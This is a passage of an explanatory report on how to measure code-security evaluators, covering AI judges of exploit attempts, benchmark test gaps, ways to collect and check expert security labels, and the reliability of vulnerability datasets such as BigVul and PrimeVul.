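The first rule failed in one V8 task when an attack reached an internal error unrelated to the target flaw, and the patched version stopped with the same error. The stricter rule failed for the opposite reason in a Linux task, where the attack triggered the target flaw but the patched version still crashed because of a related bug. Such rules are attractive because they need no human judgement, but the stricter one rejected 44% of the valid results.

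The AI judge made far fewer mistakes, but Lee and colleagues could count its 4 false positives and 13 false negatives only because people had checked the results. They inspected all 449 attack programs that the judge had confirmed and overturned two of those verdicts. They also inspected the 132 rejected programs that had crashed the vulnerable version, and accepted 13. They didn't need to read the other rejected programs, which caused no crash and so couldn't meet the task's requirements. They also settled 22 cases in which the judge was unsure, accepting 20.

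These people reviewed verdicts the judge had already given and may have been influenced by them, so the reference isn't fully independent of the judge. The paper also reports 469 valid individual attack programs, but its corrections imply 480. The totals per attempt, which the table uses, are consistent.

A threat model also matters when an attack causes the right crash, because a crash caused with administrator rights doesn't show that an ordinary user could cause it. An earlier round of the Linux tests ran every attack with full administrator rights. Lee and colleagues repeated the successful attacks on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to reach, using only an ordinary user's rights. Of GPT-5.5's 73 successes, 49 no longer worked.

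An attack that causes an unintended crash fails the assigned task, but it may still expose a serious security flaw. The agents' attacks revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google.

### What surviving the tests is worth

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) points out that BaxBench checks 13 types of weakness across the benchmark, with one to four security tests per application. Code whose only flaws fall outside these tests counts as safe. Von Arx and colleagues generated attacks for BaxBench's own applications, and these broke some programs that had survived the experts' attacks.

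The number of programs FALCON flags as insecure also depends on how many probes are requested. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write solutions to the 119 CWEval tasks and then attack them. The verifier flagged 24 programs with one probe per task and 48 when 10 to 20 were requested. With GPT-OSS-20B, a weaker attacker, the count rose only from 17 to 20.

Some of the additional 24 may be false alarms. The full verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of secure runs in the earlier comparison. If its errors were independent, 15 probes would produce at least one false alarm on about a third of secure programs. The errors probably aren't independent, and the probes differ from CWEval's tests, so one third isn't a reliable estimate, but trying more attacks does give the verifier more chances to be wrong. FALCON saves each probe and trace, so a person can repeat a doubtful attack.

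Some flaws are hard to trigger even when a tester knows where to look. *OpenAnt* (2026), a system that uses language models to find vulnerabilities, ran automatic attack tests on 190 suspected flaws. The tests confirmed 144, failed to reproduce 13 and were inconclusive on 24, while the other nine ended in an error or were blocked. Command injection was easy to confirm, but race conditions, in which the flaw appears only if two operations happen in a particular order, were difficult. For example, a shop might let a customer spend the same voucher twice if two requests arrive at almost the same moment, and repeated tests could miss that timing.

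Broken programs can also survive attacks, like the servers that became unreachable when models followed Semgrep's alerts. Lunghi and colleagues found an extreme case with FDSP, a repair method that passes Bandit's reports to a model and asks it to fix the code. On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against 26% and 33% of the applications that two Qwen models wrote without FDSP. With FDSP, no attacks succeeded, but none of the applications worked any longer.

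Testing function and security on separate tasks can hide this problem. Peng and colleagues examined a version of CodeLlama trained to write safer code. On separate benchmarks, it had looked more secure and no less capable. But on CWEval, the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4% after this training. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations altogether.

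Test programs can also be faulty. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* found that in two tasks from the DualGauge benchmark, the code never ran and an AI judge passed every security test after reading the source. BaxBench has the opposite fault in two of its application descriptions. Their security tests are designed to end without a result, so no application written from them can count as secure.

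Von Arx and colleagues write that attacks have no false positives, because a successful one demonstrates the vulnerability. This is true of the invoice test if its policy is right, but some security tests check for more than the absence of harm, such as the specific errors SecEvalPlus requires. *AuraForge* (2026) measured how often tests fail secure code, using 82 tasks where human-written and automatically synthesised tests both checked for the attack's effect. The human-written tests wrongly failed 12.7% of secure solutions, compared with 3.1% for the synthesised ones, often because the human-written tests also required one exact value.

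When code fails a security test, it is therefore worth checking what happened during the attack. If Bob's screen shows Alice's memo, anyone with two accounts can repeat the attack, so there is little need to trust the tool or the person who found it. The value of a pass depends on which attacks the tests include, and someone has to judge which ones are missing.

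## Collecting labels from security experts

Any security specialist can give an opinion on which attacks a test suite is missing, but reviewers overlook flaws and disagree about what counts as a flaw. Turning their opinions into labels for scoring other evaluators therefore takes more care.

### Fixing the question

Reviewers who are asked "Is this code secure?" must each choose a threat model, and they may choose different ones. For `get_invoice`, the function that returned any invoice by its number, a better question is "Can a logged-in customer read another account's invoice?"

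The definition that Lunghi and colleagues gave their two engineers referred to the context of the task, but each engineer still had to decide what that context was. Suppose a task asks for a script that checks whether a computer is reachable, and the model's script pastes the computer's name into a system command. If people run the script only on their own laptops, anyone who types a malicious name attacks only their own computer. If the script runs behind a web form, strangers could run commands on the server. Two reviewers could therefore read the code correctly and still disagree about whether it is secure. An instruction such as "assume that strangers control all input" would resolve this disagreement.

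The instructions should also ask for a reason. A label for `get_invoice` might look like this:

```text
Question:    Can a customer read another account's invoice?
Verdict:     insecure
Attack:      log in as Bob, request the number of Alice's invoice
Assumption:  no other code restricts invoices by account
Confidence:  high
```

If a reviewer records the attack and the assumption behind an "insecure" verdict, a colleague who doubts the verdict can try the attack or check the assumption. With the verdict alone, the colleague would have to repeat the whole review. A "secure" verdict can't include an attack, but it can list the weaknesses the reviewer looked for, so that nobody later assumes it covers more.

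### Showing enough of the program

The record needs its "assumption" line because code elsewhere in the application may restrict access to the invoices. A reviewer who sees only the function has to guess whether it does, and may guess wrong. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked developers to review a program that used an outdated algorithm to protect passwords. One developer who missed the problem said they had expected another part of the software to configure the algorithm.

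Showing everything isn't practical either, since a web application may have hundreds of routes. A compromise is to show the function, the code that calls it, the code it calls and a written policy on who may see what. Reviewers should also be free to answer "can't tell", because otherwise a guess looks the same as a finding. If many answers are "can't tell", the reviewers need to see more code.

Reviewers can use more context than the evaluator their labels will help to score. An analyser may be wrong because it reads only one file, and the labels should make such errors detectable.

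### What reviewers find and miss

Braz and colleagues gave 150 participants, most of them software engineers, the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. One of four groups received no instructions about security. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and two of those also received a checklist.

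| Instructions | Reviewers | Found password in log | Found weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, plus 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, plus 7-item tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, which doesn't match its own count.

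Almost everyone missed the password in the log without the security instruction, and slightly more than half still missed it with the instruction. Neither checklist made a significant difference, although the short one contained only questions relevant to this code. According to the abstract, asking for a security review made detection eight times as probable, but eight is the odds ratio. The detection rate for the two flaws combined rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5.

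The kind of flaw affects whether reviewers find it at least as much as the instructions do. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants reviewed a feature for managing employees' vacations. One version contained a textbook SQL injection, which 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found. The other accepted a negative amount, which benefited the user, and only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) noticed. The paper's text gives 18% for this group, which again doesn't match the counts.

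The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative amount. Even with the hint, 45 of the 66 reviewers couldn't find the negative amount in about 145 lines of code. Some of them mistook an ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

Taint analysis handles SQL injection well, but static analysers tend to miss flaws like the negative amount, which resembles the missing ownership check in `get_invoice`. People in this experiment also did worst on that kind of flaw, which counts against the claim that human review makes up for the analysers' weaknesses.

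Most of the participants weren't security specialists, and specialists may do much better. Before their 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code, and each found both flaws. Two people and two flaws are too few to establish a detection rate. Ordinary code review misses a lot, since many open-source projects that require it still discover large numbers of vulnerabilities after release (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021).

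Years of experience may be a poor way to choose reviewers. In an older experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. It would be safer to test candidates on programs with known flaws, mixed with repaired versions of the same programs, to see how many flaws they miss and whether they flag the repaired code as well.

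### Hiding the tools' verdicts and the author

Reviewers should label each program before they see any tool's results. A reviewer who knows that Semgrep raised no alert may search less carefully and miss a flaw that Semgrep also missed. Semgrep's measured recall would then be too high, because some of the vulnerable programs it missed would be labeled "secure".

Some studies use the tools' output to produce the labels. Firouzi and Ghafari describe one in which people reviewed the warnings from Bandit and CodeQL and discarded the false ones. This removes false alarms, but it can't reveal a flaw that both tools missed. Another study counted a program as insecure if a manual reviewer, CodeQL or Bandit flagged it. If we scored CodeQL against those labels, none of its alerts would count as false alarms, because every program it flagged would be labeled insecure.

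Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers examined both the code and the critiques GPT-4o had written while revising its own drafts. The paper doesn't say whether they labelled each program before reading its critique. If they didn't, the model's account of what it had fixed may have influenced their labels. This could help explain why programs with specific critiques, which named a line or a function for example, were labelled secure 64% of the time, compared with 56% for programs with general critiques. Specific critiques may have helped the model write better code, but they could also have made the code look safer to reviewers.

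Reviewers can use a tool's analysis if they make their own judgement first. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. Engineers looked for broken tasks, such as those whose tests required something missing from the instructions. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before consulting an automated analysis. The audit assessed benchmark quality, not security, but the same order would work for security labels.

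For a similar reason, reviewers shouldn't be told whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A reviewer who expects AI-written code to be careless may search it more thoroughly than a person's code, which would distort a comparison between the two. Hiding the origin is harder than hiding an alert because style and comments can reveal it. A comment such as "host validated above" may also reassure a reviewer when no validation exists. Stripping comments from every program avoids this but also removes some information that a reviewer would normally have.

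### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers should label the same programs without seeing each other's answers. Lunghi and colleagues drew 50 programs at random for their engineers, here called A and B. Their published totals give this table:

| | B: secure | B: insecure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: secure | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: insecure | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

The engineers gave the same answer for 15 + 18 = 33 programs, or 66%. But they would have agreed fairly often even if they had assigned their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

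κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For the two engineers, the calculation goes like this:

1. A called 60% of the programs secure and B called 34% secure. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "secure" for 0.60 × 0.34 = 20.4% of the programs.
2. Both would say "insecure" for 0.40 × 0.66 = 26.4%.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 20.4% + 26.4% = 46.8%.
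4. Kappa is (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.192 / 0.532 = 0.36.

So the engineers achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Lunghi and colleagues call this "fair" agreement, based on a widely used scale. With only 50 programs, kappa is uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.61.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when insecure programs are rare. If two reviewers each flag 5 programs out of 100 but have only one of those in common, they agree on 92% of the programs. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. The reviewers disagree about eight of the nine programs that either of them flagged.

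The table suggests why A and B disagreed, which kappa can't show. A called 13 more programs secure than B did, so they had to disagree on at least 13. Even if they had agreed on all the others, kappa would have been only 0.51. A was the more lenient one in 15 of their 17 disagreements. If each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 400 times. Most of the disagreement probably came from B applying a stricter standard, and clearer instructions might have prevented it.

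A paper that relied on A would report that 60% of these programs were secure, while one that relied on B would report 34%.

### Why another study reached 0.94

Firouzi and Ghafari report a kappa of 0.94, which is close to perfect agreement. If 39% of the programs that both reviewers labelled were insecure, as in the whole dataset, this kappa corresponds to about three disagreements in 108 programs.

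Their reviewers had a much easier question to answer because they checked each program only for the weakness its task targeted. Reviewers are less likely to assume different threat models when asked "Can this query be injected?" than when asked "Could anyone exploit this program?" A narrow question is also quicker to answer and makes it easier to compare models on a particular weakness.

The labels don't cover weaknesses other than the one each task targeted. `search_invoices`, the function that pasted a customer's search text into a database command, correctly limited its normal results to the customer's own account. If its task had targeted missing authorisation, a reviewer could reasonably have labelled it secure, even though a malicious search would list everyone's passwords. Firouzi and Ghafari acknowledge this limit, yet their abstract calls 61% of the programs "genuinely secure". The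 labels support only the claim that 61% lacked the target weakness.

The two studies differ in more than the question. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers were a PhD student and a master's student working under the same faculty expert, so they may have shared habits that two independent engineers wouldn't. The paper also reports kappa after describing how the reviewers discussed their disagreements and sent unresolved ones to the expert. If kappa was calculated from the labels they settled on after discussion, 0.94 would overstate how well they had agreed independently. Nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the gap between 0.36 and 0.94 comes from the narrower question.

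The second reviewer labelled one program from each task, or 108 of the 1,080, so the other 972 labels depend on one person's judgement. At the same rate of disagreement, a second reviewer would have disputed about 27 of them. The feedback system that Firouzi and Ghafari propose in the same paper is stricter, because it uses new feedback only after two reviewers have approved it.

High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct. Suppose both students had learned to check a redirect by looking for a comparison with the host name, and neither knew that browsers treat a backslash as a slash. They would both pass the repaired redirect function every time, with a kappa of 1, even in an application where `https://evil.com\@example.com` bypassed the check.

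### Settling disputes

After measuring agreement, a study usually needs one final label per program. Majority vote is the obvious method, but it works badly for flaws that most reviewers miss. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 21% chance of noticing a flaw, the detection rate for the negative amount, and that their chances are independent. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of them notices it, but only about a 7% chance that three or more do and form a majority, which is lower than the 21% chance for one reviewer working alone.

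A single reviewer who can describe a working attack should outweigh four who saw nothing wrong. But flagging every program that any reviewer doubts would produce too many false alarms, since each additional reviewer adds some. When reviewers disagree, an adjudicator, ideally a more experienced specialist, has to examine their reasons. If one reviewer says that Bob can read Alice's invoice and another says he can't, someone can run the application to find out.

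Some disputes can't be settled by such a test. A and B may agree about what a script does but disagree about whether strangers will reach it. The adjudicator then has to decide which threat model applies, add the decision to the instructions and ask both reviewers to reconsider every program it affects. If the adjudicator rules on each program separately, similar programs may end up with different labels.

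The study should publish the engineers' original labels along with the adjudicator's decisions. If it reported only a final figure of, say, 47% secure for Lunghi and colleagues' programs, readers wouldn't know that one engineer said 60% and the other 34%. Someone who works with a stricter threat model might want the second engineer's labels. Dropping the disputed programs and scoring tools only on the rest may make the tools look better than they are, because the remaining programs are probably the easier cases.

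### Planting known flaws

Reviewers can agree with each other and still all miss the same flaw. One way to estimate how much they miss is seeding, or mixing programs with known flaws into the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch. Braz and colleagues used a simple version in their 2021 experiment, planting an ordinary bug next to the vulnerability to check whether participants were making an effort. Of the 146 participants, 76 found the bug.

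Suppose a study mixes 40 programs with known flaws into 360 whose status is unknown, and the reviewers can't tell which are which. They flag 28 of the 40, so their estimated detection rate is 70%. They also flag 90 of the 360, and a second check confirms that all 90 are insecure. If the reviewers also caught 70% of the insecure programs among the 360, the total number of insecure programs in that group is about 90 / 0.7, or 129. The base rate would then be 36% instead of the 25% calculated from the labels.

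That estimate is rough because it rests on only 40 planted flaws. The detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 84%, which would put the number of insecure programs between 107 and 161.

A worse problem is that the planted flaws may be easier to find than the real ones. For example, a study might plant only SQL injections, which reviewers catch 65% of the time, when the real flaws involve negative amounts, which they catch 21% of the time. If there are 100 real flaws, the reviewers will find about 21, and the correction will raise the estimate to only 32. The planted flaws therefore need to resemble the mistakes that models make. Good candidates are programs that passed the static analysers and an early review but were later successfully attacked. The attack showed that they are insecure, so the test of the reviewers doesn't depend on another reviewer's opinion.

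Planting repaired programs as well gives an estimate of the false-alarm rate. But it is harder to establish that a program is repaired than that it is broken, so someone should check the reviewers' reasons before counting a flag on a repaired program as a mistake.

### How many labels, and at what cost

For a random sample of n programs, the approximate 95% margin of error around a proportion p is

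1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 labels, 7 with 200 and 3 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Fifty labels can therefore show that insecure code is common, but they can't distinguish a model that writes insecure code 45% of the time from one that does so 55% of the time. Estimating an analyser's recall is harder, because only the insecure programs count towards it. If 20 of 50 programs are insecure, the margin for a recall near 50% is about 22 points. If only 5% of programs are insecure, even 1,000 labels yield about 50 insecure programs, and the margin is 14 points.

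The formula also assumes that the programs are unrelated. If they were, Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 labels would give a margin of about 3 points. But GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each task, and in the extreme case where all ten share the same label, the study has only 108 independent observations and a margin of about 9 points. The true margin is probably between these two figures. Labelling one program from each of 1,000 tasks would give a more precise estimate of how often a model's code is insecure than labelling ten from each of 100.

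OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro gives an idea of how much labour expert labelling takes. An automated filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI trained experienced software engineers on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the difficult cases. Five engineers then reviewed each of the 286 tasks, assigned a label and a severity based on concrete evidence, and passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further review. That makes 1,430 reviews before any follow-up. OpenAI doesn't report the hours or the cost, but at an assumed 20 minutes each, these reviews would take nearly 480 hours. At the same rate, five reviews of each of Firouzi and Ghafari's 1,080 programs would take 1,800 hours.

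The engineers identified 249 of the 286 tasks as broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated the same tasks and a researcher, who made the final decision, identified 200 as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't marked, so both totals leave out any broken tasks among them. If 5% of the 445 were broken, that would add about 22. Reviewing a random sample of the unmarked tasks would have given an estimate of how many were broken.

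With a budget of 1,000 reviews, a study could label 1,000 programs once and report a margin of error of 3 points, but it couldn't measure how much the result depends on the reviewer. If it instead labelled 800 programs once and gave a random 200 of them to a second reviewer, it could measure disagreement, and the margin of error for the first reviewer's rate would grow only to about 3.5 points. The 26-point gap between Lunghi and colleagues' engineers suggests that measuring disagreement is worth this small loss of precision. Labelling more programs would have made each engineer's figure more precise without bringing their standards closer together.

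## Checking labels reused from recorded vulnerabilities

Expert labels are expensive, but researchers can cheaply make labels from the records of many thousands of vulnerabilities that developers have already found and fixed. They usually start from CVE, a public list that, unlike the CWE catalogue, records specific vulnerabilities in specific products. A script looks up a CVE entry and finds the commit, or saved set of code changes, that fixed the flaw. It labels the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and labels the repaired versions and the unchanged functions as secure.

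BigVul, one of the most popular vulnerability datasets, labels almost 189,000 C and C++ functions, about 6% of them as vulnerable. Roughly, it counts a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. This assumes that security fixes change only faulty functions, which often isn't true.

### One fix, four labels

Zstandard, or zstd, is Facebook's open-source compression library. One security fix changed four of its functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, tested each of them. In simplified form, with a plus sign marking each added line, the fix looks like this:

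```diff
  /* ZSTD_buildCTable */
+ if (dstCapacity == 0) return ERROR(dstSize_tooSmall);
  *op = codeTable[0];

  /* each of the other three functions */
+ DEBUGLOG(...);
```

The first function wrote a byte of output without checking whether the output buffer had room for it. If the buffer was full, the byte overwrote whatever came next in memory. In the other three functions, the commit only added debugging messages.

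Zhang and Chen's system compressed a specially chosen input into a 192-byte buffer. The old version of the code wrote one byte past the end, while the fixed version returned an error. The system also ran the changed lines in the other three functions and found no fault there, so three of the four labels were wrong. The CVE entry calls the flaw a race condition, although the fault was a missing check, so a study that sorted flaws by their recorded type would have misclassified it.

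Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, traced the causes of 146 wrong labels they found in samples from three datasets. In 71 cases, the commit changed a function that was not vulnerable to support a fix elsewhere, for example by passing an extra buffer size to the function that needed it. Another 34 labels came from unrelated edits, such as new comments. The other 41 came from mistakes in identifying which commits were security fixes. Of these, 27 were in Devign, whose makers searched commit messages for security-related words.

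### "Secure" can mean "not yet reported"

The "secure" labels are even less reliable. A function gets one if the records contain no fix for it, but it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, describe how this produces contradictions in BigVul. When a fix changes one function in a file, the dataset labels the others as secure. If developers later find and fix a flaw in one of those, the dataset contains the same code under both labels. In an earlier dataset, vulnerabilities that were present but not yet reported outnumbered the known ones by at least two to one.

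Zhang and Chen searched three datasets, BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, for functions with contradictory labels. Of 25,807 distinct functions labelled "vulnerable", 2,707 were also labelled "secure" somewhere in the datasets. A contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong, since the "vulnerable" label may be a mistake if the function's only change was an added debugging message. The search also finds only flaws that somebody eventually reported. If an analyser detects an unreported flaw, it counts as a false alarm under these labels.

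### Three audits and three standards

The three main manual audits each estimated how many "vulnerable" labels were right. Croft and colleagues had two people check 70 functions from each dataset. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, checked 50 from each, with three reviewers and a majority vote for most datasets. Risse and colleagues had two security researchers check 100 from each. The two agreed on 82% of the functions before discussing the rest.

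| | Devign labels upheld | Other labels upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 80% | BigVul 54%, D2A 29% |
| Ding and colleagues | 24% | SVEN 94% |
| Risse and colleagues | 47% | BigVul 39%, DiverseVul 65% |

The three figures for Devign are too far apart for sampling error to explain, and the teams applied different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported flaw, and they accepted labels they found ambiguous. Risse and colleagues required the function itself to be the source of the flaw. Ding and colleagues also rejected labels when the flaw was spread across several functions.

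Croft and colleagues write that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. This rules out another reason Risse and colleagues suggest for the gap, that the 80% also covers functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often right.

The audits are also expert labels, and they have the same problem with definitions that divided Lunghi and colleagues' two engineers. Zhang and Chen compared the verdicts on 70 BigVul functions that both Croft's and Risse's teams had checked. The teams agreed on 54, with a kappa of 0.55.

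Devign did poorly even though people had helped to label it. They judged whether each commit was a security fix, and then every function in an accepted commit was labelled "vulnerable". Ding and colleagues found that many of the accepted commits fixed no vulnerability. SVEN, whose labels were checked by hand, did much better, but it has only 803 vulnerable functions and covers nine types of weakness. D2A takes its labels from a static analyser's warnings that disappeared after a fix, and most of those warnings were false alarms.

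Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from 2020 to 2024 on machine-learning vulnerability detectors and found that 36 used the BigVul dataset and 36 used Devign. Zhang and Chen report that BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul were still widely used in 2026.

PrimeVul is Ding and colleagues' attempt to keep the cheap method but discard its worst labels. It accepts a function as vulnerable under either of two rules:

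- The function is the only one that the security fix changed.
- The description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government collection of CVE entries, names the function. Naming its file is enough if the fix changed no other function in that file.

In samples checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the second were right. The first rule would reject all four zstd functions, including the faulty one. PrimeVul therefore over-represents flaws with small, well-documented repairs, which may be easier or harder to detect than others.

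Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a code model, on BigVul. Its F1 score was 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.) Training the model on PrimeVul raised its PrimeVul score only to 18%. PrimeVul also removes duplicate functions and tests models on newer code than they trained on, so wrong labels explain only part of the drop.

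### Functions that can't be judged alone

Even a correct label may be impossible to derive from the labeled function alone. One function in DiverseVul, from a machine-learning library, divides by `num_splits` and crashes if it is zero. Whether an attacker can make it zero depends on the calling code, which the dataset entry doesn't include.

Risse and colleagues found that, for all 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable, a reader needed something outside the function to see the vulnerability, most often another function's code or the possible values of an argument. They also took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a context that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82, so nobody could confirm those labels by reading the functions alone. This doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because the invented contexts weren't the real ones.

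The result may be less extreme for other kinds of code, because the functions were mainly in C, where a caller can often cause a crash by passing a bad value. `search_invoices`, the Python function with the SQL injection, both reads the customer's text and sends it to the database, so most of the evidence is in the function.

If the functions don't contain enough information, it is odd that detectors score so well on them. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurred in a function. It had an F1 score of 86% on BigVul, compared with 96% for the best published detector, and training and testing took half an hour on a laptop. On DiverseVul it scored 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector. A high score on BigVul is therefore poor evidence that a detector can analyze code for security flaws, though Risse and colleagues didn't show that the published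 detectors rely on word counts.

### Checking labels by running the code

Risse and colleagues spent more than 150 hours checking 300 functions. At that rate, checking all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul would take nearly 18,000 hours. Zhang and Chen checked them with an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, for about $60,000.

For each label, the agent rebuilt the program as it was just before and just after the fix. It looked for an input that triggered the flaw in the old version, then tried the same input on the new one. It confirmed a label only if it could trace the fault to the labelled function. Its first attempt on zstd failed this requirement because its own test program had made the illegal write.

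A failed attack wasn't enough to overturn a label. The agent had to show, among other things, that the disputed line had run, that the input targeted the suspected flaw, and that the tools could have detected that flaw. It also had to explain from the source code why the function wasn't at fault, for example because an existing check already handled the dangerous case.

| | Labels | Confirmed | Corrected | Undecided or untested |
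|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 10,900 | 40% | 43% | 16% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 92% | 1% | 6% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 56% | 11% | 34% |
| All | 35,849 | 57% | 19% | 24% |

In total, 6,819 labels changed from "vulnerable" to "secure". Of the BigVul labels that the agent could decide, more than half were wrong, while PrimeVul's stricter rules produced mostly correct labels.

Two of the paper's authors, both with experience in vulnerability detection, then reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing the agent's conclusions. The evidence supported the agent in 545 cases, contradicted it in 12 and was insufficient in 24. One error the review found involved a BigVul entry with only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The flaw was in the missing part, and the fragment ran without a fault.

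This is strong support, but the reviewers worked from inputs and logs that the agent had produced, under criteria they had helped to write. The older audits give a more independent check. On BigVul, the agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 71 of the 92 functions that both had decided (kappa 0.55, the same as between the two human teams). In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had confirmed a flaw in a function that the researchers called secure. The researchers had either attributed the recorded flaw to another function or decided that the commit wasn't a security fix. The agent accepted any demonstrable defect in the function, even if nobody had shown that an attacker could reach it.

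The corrections changed how good existing detectors looked. On BigVul, the F1 scores of the three strongest detectors moved as follows:

| | Original labels | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| LineVul | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| DeepDFA | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

With the corrected labels, LineVul's recall hardly changed, but its precision fell from 91% to 47%. It had learned to flag the sort of function that security fixes touch, which scored well under the original labels. DeepDFA moved from third place to first, perhaps partly because Zhang and Chen readjusted the threshold for DeepDFA to suit the corrected labels, but not for the other two.

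Much of the apparent gain from retraining on the BigVul test comes from the relabelled functions. When Zhang and Chen removed those functions from the test, the retrained versions of CodeT5 and LineVul did worse than the originals. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The audit left most of the data untouched. The cleaned collection has about 16,000 functions labeled vulnerable and 522,000 labeled secure, and nearly all of the "secure" labels are still based on no one having reported a vulnerability. Even a corrected label shows only that the function did not cause one particular suspected flaw under the conditions tested.

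### Flaws from one company's own records

For *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, two Airbnb engineers collected flaws that their company had confirmed and fixed in its own production code, which avoided the need to label functions. The reports came from outside researchers paid through a bug bounty programme, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and the company's own engineers. Each flaw had to be present just before its fix and absent just after.

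The engineers built two sets of cases. In the first, an AI reviewer sees the code change that introduced a flaw. An AI system suggested which change was responsible, and one of the authors confirmed it by hand, leaving 40 cases. In the second, the reviewer searches the whole codebase as it was just before the fix. This set has 49 cases, but an AI judge did the before-and-after check, so a human confirmed the cases themselves only in the first set.

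This solves two of the problems with BigVul. The reference is a flaw that somebody reported and the company confirmed, so a function isn't labelled vulnerable just because a fix added a debugging message to it. The reviewer can also read the rest of the code, including the company's own authorisation rules, which public datasets rarely cover.

The cases are still a selected sample, because they include only flaws that somebody found and that a code change could fix. Authorisation flaws were so common in the reports that the engineers had to choose how many to include. The engineers also dropped flaws that arose from several changes together, such as one that adds faulty code and another that switches it on. Some of the internal reports came from static analysers, so scoring the same analysers on those cases would be circular.

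The records aren't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate either. In one case, the AI reviewer reported missing authorisation checks on five parts of a service, but the recorded flaw was in a sixth. The reviewer got no credit, although its findings may all have been real. The study therefore measures only recall. Its ranking of models also depended on the task. In the first set, GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws and Sonnet 4.6 found 32%. In the second set, Sonnet 4.6 found 71% and GPT-5.5 found 61%. With so few cases, neither gap is statistically significant.

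### Before borrowing a dataset

A study that wants to reuse recorded labels can test them first on a few hundred functions:

1. **Draw a random sample from each class.** Remove duplicates first, and check that the sample resembles the code under study. Linux and Chrome supply over a third of Zhang and Chen's cleaned collection, so a detector's recall there may say little about AI-written web applications in Python.
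2. **Relabel it blind.** Mix the two classes, hide the original labels and have two reviewers follow the same procedure as for new expert labels.
3. **Count the errors in each class separately.** An overall figure can look excellent when the labels are bad.
4. **Test how much context the labels need.** Reviewers should first judge each function using only what the evaluator will see, and then judge it again with the whole program.

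To see why the third step matters, suppose a dataset has 10,000 functions, with 500 labeled "vulnerable" and the rest "secure". If 40% of the "vulnerable" labels and 2% of the "secure" labels are wrong, there are 200 errors in the first group and 190 in the second. The labels are then 96% accurate overall, but only 300 of the 490 vulnerable functions are labeled correctly.

The "secure" class needs the larger sample. If reviewers check 100 of its labels and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. In this example, that would be 285 vulnerable functions labeled secure, almost as many as are correctly labeled vulnerable. Reviewers will also miss some flaws, so the real number could be higher.

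If the reviewers often answer "can't tell" in the fourth step until they see the whole program, the evaluator needs the whole program too. Otherwise it has to guess, and the word-count classifier shows that guesses can score well. Training a similar classifier on the reused data takes little time. If it scores almost as well as the best detectors, the dataset is a poor way to compare them.

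## Validating an AI judge against expert labels

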